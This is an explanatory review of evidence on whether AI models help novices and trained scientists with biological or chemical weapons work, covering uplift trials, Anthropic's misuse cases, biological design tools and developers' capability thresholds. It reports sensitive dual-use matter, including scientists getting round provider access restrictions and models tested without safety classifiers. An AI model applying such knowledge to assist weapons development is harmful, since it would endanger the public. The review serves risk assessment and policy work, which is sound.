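An ethical trial cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so researchers substitute a harmless task. In a laboratory, this is usually an ordinary procedure that uses a safe organism and requires some of the same skills. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes what makes a good substitute. The task has to be safe even when someone botches it, and it should resemble something an attacker would have to do. Success should be measured rather than judged by an observer. The task should also be hard enough that hardly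 anyone finishes it without AI, because if most people can do it with a search engine, AI has little room to improve their results.

Cheaper trials ask participants for a written plan, which experts grade without knowing who used AI. The trials that RAND and OpenAI published in 2024 used this method, and neither found a statistically significant advantage for participants with AI. Written plans can cover scenarios too dangerous for a laboratory trial, but a plan that experts rate highly can still fail when someone tries to carry it out.

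### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. Most of the team work at Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Between June and August 2025, 153 beginners worked in a laboratory there in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. None had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects.

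The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group used the best models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind offered that summer, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All 153 participants received four hours of training in how to use language models before they learned which group they were in. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, and neither group could use email or messaging to ask other people for help.

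The tasks used harmless materials to stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, chose their own supplies from a stock list, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, how many people completed all three "core" tasks. The table combines their figures with the single-task figures from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account of the trial.

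| Completed | AI plus internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% |
| Extension task | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure but better on four of the five tasks. The gap was widest on the first core task, which AI users also finished about six days sooner. Among all participants, that gap fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059, where the usual standard is below 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of AI users and 63 per cent of internet users completed the task, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This second result calls for some caution because the researchers compared the groups on several tasks and in two sets of participants,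 and each extra comparison makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group did better on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent comparisons would be, because the same people are counted at every step and nobody reaches a late step without passing the earlier ones. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and did it because so few people had finished. The result is a reason to suspect a modest benefit, but the range includes no benefit.

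### Four successes against five

Nine people finished the core tasks, four of them in the AI group. The P value for this main result was 0.759. If AI made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to be in either group, and at least four would be in the AI group about 76 per cent of the time. The result is therefore what one would expect if AI had no effect on finishing the core tasks, but it is also compatible with AI helping a good deal.

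Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8 per cent. It would have needed 13 successes, or 17 per cent, for its lead over the internet group's five to be statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. So AI could have cut a beginner's chance of finishing to about a quarter, or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

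Hong and colleagues calculated the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. The trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 to about 12.3 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance if AI tripled the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17.4 per cent.

The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. At those rates, 75 people in each group would have been plenty. But the tasks were much harder than their advisers and pilot tests had suggested. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 12.3 per cent.

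The trial shows that the models of mid-2025 did not enable most beginners to do this work in eight weeks. Only four of the 77 beginners with AI finished, and the 95 per cent interval for the group's success rate has an upper limit of about 13 per cent. If a quarter of beginners with AI could have finished, there is almost no chance that so few would have done so.

Many specialists had expected higher figures. Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters and experts to predict them, and the median predictions were 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the AI group. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent, and superforecasters the most accurate, at 8 and 16 per cent. The virologists may have forgotten how hard their work is to learn, like the former weapons scientists who told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that terrorists could easily do the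 work they once did.

The predictions were wrong about how many people would finish, but they may have been right about how much AI helps. The predicted rise in the success rate from 12 to 27 per cent is a 2.25-fold increase, which lies inside the trial's interval.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory, had no need for secrecy, and didn't have to combine the tasks, some of which were simplified, into a single project. It was harder in that they had only 156 hours, couldn't study the tasks at home, and had less reason to persist than a fanatic would. In a personal post for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, argues that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI would do in the real world.

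### A large advantage on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result eight days after the Active Site paper. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) The researchers, mainly from the AI data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, gave 57 beginners biological questions and design problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest of these. The AI users could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and check one against another.

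Zhang and colleagues report that beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, so it slightly overstates the change in accuracy, which more than tripled from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. Starting from 5 per cent, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12 and 27 per cent. Even the low end is a clear improvement, but beginners with AI still got most answers wrong.

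On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners averaged 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, while experts using the internet averaged 22.2 per cent. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But the models often scored higher alone than the beginners who used them, so many beginners would have done better by copying a model's answers. On a set about molecular biology, for example, models alone scored 49.2 per cent and beginners with AI scored 25.3 per cent.

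The evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. Results for six of the eight question sets come from the same ten people, who had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 participants mostly did one task each. Everyone knew when they were using AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few participants found questions from two of the public sets online with the answers, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those sets. These problems would not easily produce a threefold difference, but they make its exact size doubtful.

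One set, a long design problem in virology, showed no benefit. AI users averaged 53.4 per cent on it and internet users 58.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given both groups the key scientific paper. If so, part of AI's advantage elsewhere came from finding information, and that advantage shrinks when a person already has the right source. The explanation is uncertain because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to help.

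*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post written with AI assistance, overstates its case in objecting that this was the only set with a plausible connection to weapons. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses some of the same tests, another set covers germs that biosecurity experts chose because of their potential use in weapons. The post's criticism about safeguards is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 per cent of AI users gave no sign of difficulty with the models' restrictions, and concluded that they hardly hinder misuse. But most of the questions were ordinary enough that a model had little reason to refuse them, so they were a poor test of its restrictions.

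The two February trials measured different abilities, so their results don't conflict. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, concludes that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are weakening faster than the physical ones. It describes an important case that neither trial covered, in which a beginner uses AI to design an experiment and trained staff or automated equipment carry it out. The beginner's lack of laboratory skill would then offer little protection, and safety would depend largely on whether the people running the laboratory checked what they were asked to do.

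### Smaller trials and written plans

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran their laboratory trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used only the internet, and the other five also used ChatGPT with o1, a model from 2024. Three of the AI users and one of the others finished a routine three-day task on the first attempt. After a second attempt, four AI users and three of the others had finished. A final check confirmed the intended product for only three AI users and two of the others.

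These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped. With three successes in the internet group, even a perfect score for the AI group would have given a P value of 0.22. An expert also gave hints to anyone who got stuck, which probably helped both groups finish. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and argue that watching how people use AI is more informative at this stage than testing for significance. For example, in preparatory sessions they saw a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk repeatedly tell volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Volunteers also found the spoken and video help distracting and mostly went back to text.

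*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a very large trial that Amazon and the risk consultancy Nemesys Insights ran on paper. The 527 participants, who had limited scientific training, wrote plans for hypothetical attacks. Some used an unreleased AI model, some used only an internet search, and others wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

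Gupta and colleagues found "material uplift" only for radiological weapons, and none for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. Amazon then retrained the model and changed its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits in a repeat test. The radiological result is a useful warning because most other trials have looked only at biology. The negative results don't rule out a smaller benefit, or one that appeared only in new plans, because an improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale for both new and revised plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

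Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, published the newest trial in November 2026. It recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave them five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Reflection's model, Beam, and ten used a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Beam users averaged 0.4 and the Kimi users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user scored 56, which was about 85 per cent of that group's total.

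The trial can't establish Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives beginners material uplift, because it had no group without AI. It was designed to measure marginal risk, meaning whether Beam adds to the risk Kimi K3 already poses, and with 20 people it could do that only roughly. The zeros are still mildly reassuring about what untrained people can do in an afternoon, though they may partly reflect refusals, since Beam refused about two-thirds of high-risk biological requests in a separate test. One participant did score high, and an average can hide such a person. This matters because an attack needs only one capable attacker, and a trial with ten people in each group will usually miss an ability that one person in a hundred has.

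### Why high test scores don't carry over to the laboratory

AI models overtook experts on written tests some time ago. Righetti notes that o3, one of the models the Active Site participants used, outscored 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities. Reflection reports that Beam scored 52 per cent on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.1 per cent for experts. Yet nine of the ten beginners who had Beam's help scored zero on their plans.

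One reason is that the expert who writes a test question has already recognized that something has gone wrong, picked out the relevant facts and described them in the right technical terms. A beginner may see only a cloudy liquid and not know whether it should be cloudy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) makes a related criticism of older tests, which rely on charts and pictures chosen for scientific papers. Everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments and ambiguous images, so OpenAI built a new test from 100 routine tasks with raw data. That should make the test more like real laboratory work, but no beginners take part in it.

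Beginners also have trouble judging the answers. In the Active Site trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks. AI users made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet users, but were no more likely to request the right ones. An expert might have caught the mistakes. The beginners seem to have noticed that something was wrong, since the AI users considered AI less useful by the eighth week than they had in the second. Over the same period, the internet users became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

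Errors also accumulate over a long project. A test score is an average over separate questions, whereas a laboratory procedure fails if one essential step fails. If a project requires 20 correct decisions and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Repeating a failed step improves the chances, but only if people can tell which step failed.

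Tacit knowledge explains some of the rest. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some skills are easier to copy from a video than from a description. However, more than half of the internet group completed the first core task without a mentor, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from one. That result supports Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who warn biosecurity specialists in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* against relying too heavily on people's inexperience in the laboratory. Still, the low rate of full completion shows that inexperience stopped most people.

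Finally, people may not use everything a model can do. Two-fifths of the AI users in the Active Site trial never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret images. But those who used AI more did no better on the first core task, so more practice with chatbots might not have changed much. The test scores may overstate how useful a model is to beginners. People more skilled with AI may also be able to do more than the trial's participants did.

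Written tests were more useful when models did badly on them, because a developer could argue that a model that knew less than the experts was unlikely to help a beginner much. All 13 open-weight models that Reflection compared scored above the typical expert on a test about human pathogens, so a high score no longer distinguishes a risky model from a safe one. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of this literature that focuses on how far the tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. The probability of an attack also depends on motive, materials and secrecy, so it can't be read directly from a test score or a trial result.

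### What the 2025 trials say about the models of late 2026

The Active Site participants mostly used models that are now well over a year old. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to Righetti, and participants got some of them only near the end. The trial shows what beginners could do with AI in the summer of 2025, and how reassuring it is depends on why AI failed to help them.

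Better models could remove the main obstacle for novices if it was bad advice, but not quickly if it was poor manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier. It also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice and correct some of the same mistakes.

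This is the best available reason to think that a repeat of the trial would turn out differently. In the example with 20 decisions, raising a model's accuracy from 90 to 98 per cent increases the chance of a flawless run from 12 to 67 per cent. A moderate improvement in advice could therefore suddenly improve results. But users must also be able to carry out the advice. The models' wrong recommendations most clearly affected the second core task, which 16 per cent of AI users completed. Only 18 per cent completed the third. Even if every AI user had passed the second task, no more than 18 per cent could have finished all three unless more of them had also completed the third, perhaps by using the time they saved.

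Respondents to Parry and colleagues' survey expected slow change. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7 per cent of an AI group would finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They made those predictions before the analysis of the conversations came out, and they may have overreacted to one disappointing result. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate how fast models improve on written tests. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, 7 per cent looks too low, though nobody can say by how much.

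No one seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. The two trials published in the second half of the year, from Amazon and Reflection, were both done on paper. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that beginners are the wrong people to study because AI will make experts dangerous first. But there are far more beginners than experts, so even a low success rate among beginners could matter.

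Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from the tests that companies run before each release, because a good trial takes months and companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. In Righetti's experience, people who can organise such a trial are scarcer than money. The first one took a team of four more than a year. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a written test of biology, and letting the same participants use another model would cost relatively little.

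If trials ran every six months, people would use some models for months before anyone knew how much those models helped beginners. Righetti thinks this may be tolerable for models that stay under the developer's control, because the company can tighten the safeguards if the results are bad. For an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, the trial would have to come before the release.

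## Whether AI helps trained scientists and states

Most uplift trials have recruited beginners, but some biosecurity researchers think trained scientists matter more. A working biologist already has the hands-on skill that most participants in the Active Site trial lacked, and is more likely to notice when a model is wrong. A model could therefore make a malicious expert more dangerous while still being nearly useless to a malicious beginner. Governments can hire many experts, so the same argument applies to state weapons programmes.

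### Why a small gain could matter more to an expert

Suppose a beginner has a 1 in 2,500 chance of completing a dangerous project and an expert has a 1 in 10 chance. If a model doubles both chances, the expert's increases by 1 in 10, which is 250 times the beginner's increase of 1 in 2,500.

Experts may also find AI's help easier to use than novices do. Biology is so specialised that someone who has spent ten years growing cells may know little about statistics or protein design. A model can fill that gap far more easily than it can make up for a novice's lack of training.

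If experts can use a model's abilities before beginners can, they may have had its help for a year or more by the time beginners succeed in a trial. A government that waited for that result would act late. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, Bruce Ivins, was an expert.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes two dangers in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). General AI systems may let less skilled people use advanced biological methods, and they may "raise the ceiling of harm" by helping sophisticated people develop worse threats than they could before. Trials with beginners measure only the first danger. A beginner who copies a known germ is dangerous, but the second danger involves weapons for which there may be no vaccine or treatment.

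Experts may have less to gain because they already know much of what a model could tell them. A virologist with 20 years' experience might gain little beyond faster paperwork. The biggest gains could go to people with some training, such as biology graduates who can work in a laboratory but have never run a difficult project.

### Few experts, and fewer with a motive

The main counterargument is that there are far fewer trained scientists than members of the general public. Suppose one American in a million would kill on a vast scale if they could. That would be 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only an expected 0.2 among the some 200,000 Americans with doctorates in biology. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a member of the general public for the two groups to pose the same risk.

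In the earlier example, a beginner's chance of success was 1 in 2,500 and an expert's was 1 in 10. At those chances, the general public would produce 0.12 successful attackers, six times the 0.02 from experts. But if a beginner's chance were only 1 in 100,000, the general public would produce 0.003 successful attackers, and most of the risk would come from experts. So both sides could be right about different periods. Most of the risk would come from experts while models were of little use to beginners, then shift to beginners if models became good enough to make up for their lack of training.

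All of this depends on the assumption that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want an attack. Amodei suspects they are less likely, and Righetti modeled them as more likely, but there are too few cases to settle the question.

Experts are also easier to watch because they usually work in institutions, where a scientist who began an unexplained project would have to hide it from colleagues and managers and keep its samples out of the freezer records. This oversight offers real protection, but the suspected anthrax attacker worked in a US government laboratory, where security should have been strict.

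Neither point is very reassuring about states. A government doesn't have to wait for a biologist who wants to kill people, because it can recruit scientists, pay them and protect them from the police. It may not tell them what the work is for. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic thinks access to frontier models could accelerate these programmes.

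A state with a mature biological weapons programme may need AI least. AI would most plausibly help a government that has money and trained biologists but no experience of weapons work. Virologists at one Soviet institute needed about five years to learn that work. AI might shorten that period, but a contagious germ would still be a poor military weapon for the same reasons.

### Trials with experts

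There is much less evidence about experts than about beginners. OpenAI's 2024 trial of written plans included 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. The larger gain for experts would fit with their making better use of AI, but neither gain was statistically significant, so the difference could be due to chance.

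A later, stronger result comes from a planning exercise that Anthropic ran in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a significant difference. Even the best plans weren't fully workable. A good plan is more worrying from an expert than from a beginner because the expert has a better chance of carrying it out, but the exercise tested only planning.

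Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial that compares trained scientists with and without AI. One difficulty is that researchers can treat 150 beginners as roughly interchangeable, but they can't do the same with a scientist three years out of a doctorate and one who has run a laboratory for two decades. A crossover trial would reduce this problem by comparing each scientist's results with their own rather than with other people's. Each scientist would do two harmless tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, and half would use AI first.

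The law hinders more realistic tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, researchers who study too directly how AI could help with weapons risk breaking national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons. Governments also classify much of what they know about other states' use of AI. According to the same report, whether AI mainly helps experts or beginners is still debated.

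### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some evidence from outside tests. It covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of scientists who used Claude for biological research with possible relevance to weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before.

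| Subject | Institutional link | What the scientist used Claude for |
|---|---|---|
| A virus | Military research institute | Help with a grant application and research papers |
| A virus | A credible institution, not named | Planning, data analysis and writing |
| Viruses | State-associated laboratory | A complete grant application |
| Toxins | State-supported programme | Computer-based research |
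| Toxins | National public research programme | Computer-based research and progress reports |

All five involved dual-use research, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. They worked in places where the company doesn't offer its models, and it banned the accounts it found.

The amount of help varied a lot. In the second case, the scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks but used only Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic judged to have given mainly clerical help. In the third, a much stronger model drafted the whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. This saved a scientist a lot of time and shows that a model can now do much of the thinking behind a project, but someone still had to win the grant and carry out the research.

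These are case reports, so they can't measure uplift. Nobody knows how far the same scientists would have got with a search engine, their colleagues or another company's model. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such work is.

A more useful figure for this question comes from Anthropic's review of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions", which found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic didn't publish how many. There is no comparable figure for laboratories in friendly countries, and a similar review of American universities would presumably also find plenty of dual-use research.

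Anthropic concludes from the cases that state actors of concern are using its models in significant dual-use research, often knowing that the research is dual-use. The cases support that conclusion. They also show that trained scientists want AI help, which no trial with student volunteers could establish. Anthropic doesn't read the cases as a sign of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude.

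### Whether the cases show a weapons programme

Some people who saw the findings before publication went further. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (New York Times) that Andrew Weber called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Weber oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw in them real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build dangerous pathogens.

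Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more careful. He found the military case concerning but told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Weber may know things about these countries that Anthropic can't publish, but the published cases don't establish that the scientists were weapons developers.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, cautioned that nobody can determine from the cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). All of the research concerned diseases or other threats that already exist in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military link doesn't prove much either, because the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases that could affect its troops.

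The scientists' efforts to get round Anthropic's restrictions are harder to interpret. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but says ambitious scientists may simply want the best tools available. Another expert, whom Gounder quotes anonymously, thought the scientists could be legitimate researchers seeking the help that their American and European counterparts already have.

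By a rough calculation, this secrecy is only weak evidence of a weapons programme. Suppose 1 in 100 such projects belongs to a weapons programme, and weapons scientists are three times as likely as other scientists to get round the restrictions. Of the projects whose scientists do so, 3 ÷ (3 + 99), or about 3 per cent, would then belong to a weapons programme, up from 1 per cent of all such projects. If nearly every scientist in a blocked country gets round the restrictions, the secrecy is almost no evidence.

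Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the source of funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. A scientist who had published openly on the same virus for 15 years would look very different from one whose subject was unrelated to any earlier work. Evidence of work on delivering an agent as a weapon would count for far more, since such work has no medical purpose. Intelligence agencies can find most of this much more easily than an AI company, which mainly sees what its users type.

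A scientist who is honest with an AI about their work could still be contributing to a weapon without knowing it. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head and later defected, described scientists who learned the real purpose of their work only after they were promoted.

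That precedent justifies caution, but it can also make any innocent explanation look like a cover story. Anthropic stopped the work without knowing its purpose because missing a real case could do severe harm. If the scientists were legitimate, that decision hindered medical research.

### Biological AI tools

Trained scientists can also use biological AI tools, some of which identify biological material while others propose new designs. For example, a tool might suggest a hundred new proteins that should attach to a target in the body, and a laboratory would then make and test them. Many designs fail, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that testing a tool's suggestions is still much faster than working out designs by hand.

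The best public estimate of how many of these tools are open to misuse comes from an index that RAND compiled with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The index covered 57 of the most advanced tools, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. It rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case assessment. The 13 Red tools are the basis for the figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 23 per cent of the tools have high misuse potential. Eight of the 13 (61.5 per cent) were fully open source.

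The index considered only leading tools, so it doesn't show that 23 per cent of all biological AI tools are dangerous. The rating combines what a tool can do with how easy it is to get, and doesn't mean that anyone has misused it. Still, eight highly capable tools that anyone can download are a concern, because a malicious expert would need only one that suited the project.

A separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, also cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found safeguards of any kind in only 3 per cent, or about 11 tools. Safeguards are rare partly because the tools are dual-use. A tool that predicts how a virus might change can also help people prepare a vaccine in advance. Requests to these tools are also harder to screen than requests to a chatbot. People usually have to tell a chatbot what they want in words, but they can enter a protein sequence into a specialised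 tool without giving a reason.

The index was also a snapshot, and developers keep releasing new tools. RAND is building a successor that will track them continuously, with summaries for the public and more detailed assessments for governments it trusts. Developers will be able to enter a tool's characteristics and get an estimate of its risk before deciding how to release it.

Until recently, these tools were hard to use, which gave some protection against misuse. According to the Frontier Model Forum, users often have to choose the right tool, prepare the data correctly, write their own code and interpret technical results. A journalist for Transformer with a doctorate in neuroscience said her eyes "glazed over" when she looked at some typical output. She thought doing anything with it would be exhausting, even with Claude explaining the terms.

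### General models in protein design

General AI agents are removing some of that difficulty by operating the specialised tools themselves. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model could carry out protein-design projects and reproduce biological AI tools from published research. Restricting access to a tool achieves less if a general model can rebuild it from the paper that describes it.

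By November 2026, general models could do some of the design work directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's models had designed proteins using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence of designs attaching to each of the five targets tried. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates.

Attaching to a target is an early step towards a medicine and even further from a weapon. OpenAI's experiments had nothing to do with weapons. The result matters here because it blurs the distinction between language models that help novices and specialised tools that extend what experts can do. A single model may now do both, so a government that tests the two kinds separately could miss what they can do together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly criticises present tests, most of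 which cover one tool at a time.

Experts mostly gain speed and breadth, since a laboratory that once needed a computational specialist might manage without one. It is less clear how much this helps beginners, who would still have to make the protein and test whether it worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little research on how much these chat-style connections make the tools more accessible.

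### Whether AI can produce new weapons

AI can propose harmful substances that don't exist in nature. The drug-discovery model that listed thousands of toxic molecules in 2022 showed this for chemicals, and researchers have since shown that some biological tools can generate altered versions of known toxins. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some models can also generate designs for pathogens more harmful than natural ones.

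A proposed design may not work when built, especially if it is for a virus. In 2025 the US National Academies concluded that no available AI tool could design a working new virus from scratch, because nobody had the data needed to train one. Later that year, researchers used a biological AI model to generate the complete genome of a substantially altered virus, and the virus worked. This was the first time anyone had used AI to design a whole genome.

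That virus infects bacteria and can't infect people. Viruses of its kind have small genomes and are relatively easy to test, because a scientist can grow bacteria in a dish and see whether the virus kills them. A virus that spreads between people has to enter human cells, survive the immune system and pass from one person to another, and no test in a dish can establish all of that. The result shows that AI can design a working virus, but not whether it could design one that would cause a pandemic.

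The question may stay open for a long time. To find out whether a design for a more dangerous human virus worked, somebody would have to make the virus, which could be illegal and would risk an outbreak. Public evidence will therefore come mostly from harmless substitutes and untested designs. An attacker with an untested design wouldn't know whether it worked either, and a state with secret laboratories is far better able to find out than a terrorist is.

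No public evidence shows that anyone has made a new biological or chemical weapon with AI, but developers have become less confident that their models would not help someone do so. Anthropic was sure that its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, were well below the level needed to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer say this of its current models, which matters for CB-2, its threshold for help with new weapons.

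## How AI developers and expert panels rate the danger

Before releasing a model, a developer has to use trial results, test scores and experts' impressions to judge how dangerous it is. The leading companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that they think require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published its reasoning in unusual detail, including an estimate of how likely it is that someone will develop and use a new biological or chemical weapon.

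### Capability thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it to do catastrophic damage.

CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the expertise whose scarcity now stops people from developing them. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top universities. Such a team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but a CB-2 model would let it manage the whole project without one.

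Anthropic measures this help against a world where the best AI models available are those of 2023. The fixed date matters because a company that compared each model only with the previous one could release many small improvements without any single model crossing the threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two similar levels. A model is "High" if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic's two thresholds have no equivalent of that last condition because they are written for a human attacker. OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. OpenAI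 called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a single level, which a model reaches if its help to attackers with low to medium resources adds to expected harm on a severe scale. This level is closer to a risk estimate than the other companies' levels, because expected harm depends on the number of attackers as well as the model's capabilities. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning point below this level.

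These differences make it hard to compare companies by their ratings. Two companies could test the same model and rate it differently because they assumed different attackers or baseline years.

### From test results to a rating

No formula converts a test score into a rating. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, came closer to one by requiring tests that the company chose in advance and a safety margin for a sixfold increase in a model's scale. The company dropped both requirements in October 2024 because it had concluded that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that nobody could yet say how large the margin should be. Since then, its staff have had to argue for each rating from all the evidence.

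Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model and how the company assessed its danger. Staff ran automated tests on several versions of the model saved during training, including one without safeguards, so that refusals couldn't hide what it could do. For each test, they reported the highest score any version achieved. Experts then compared the model's help with that of other sources and human specialists, and biologists wrote plans with and without the model. Anthropic's own specialists wrote up the evidence, colleagues criticised it, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

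Every three to six months Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, which covers all its public models and the safeguards around them. The chief executive and the scaling officer approve it. If they rely heavily on marginal risk, arguing that other companies' models already pose much of the same danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. (The trust elects most of the board.)

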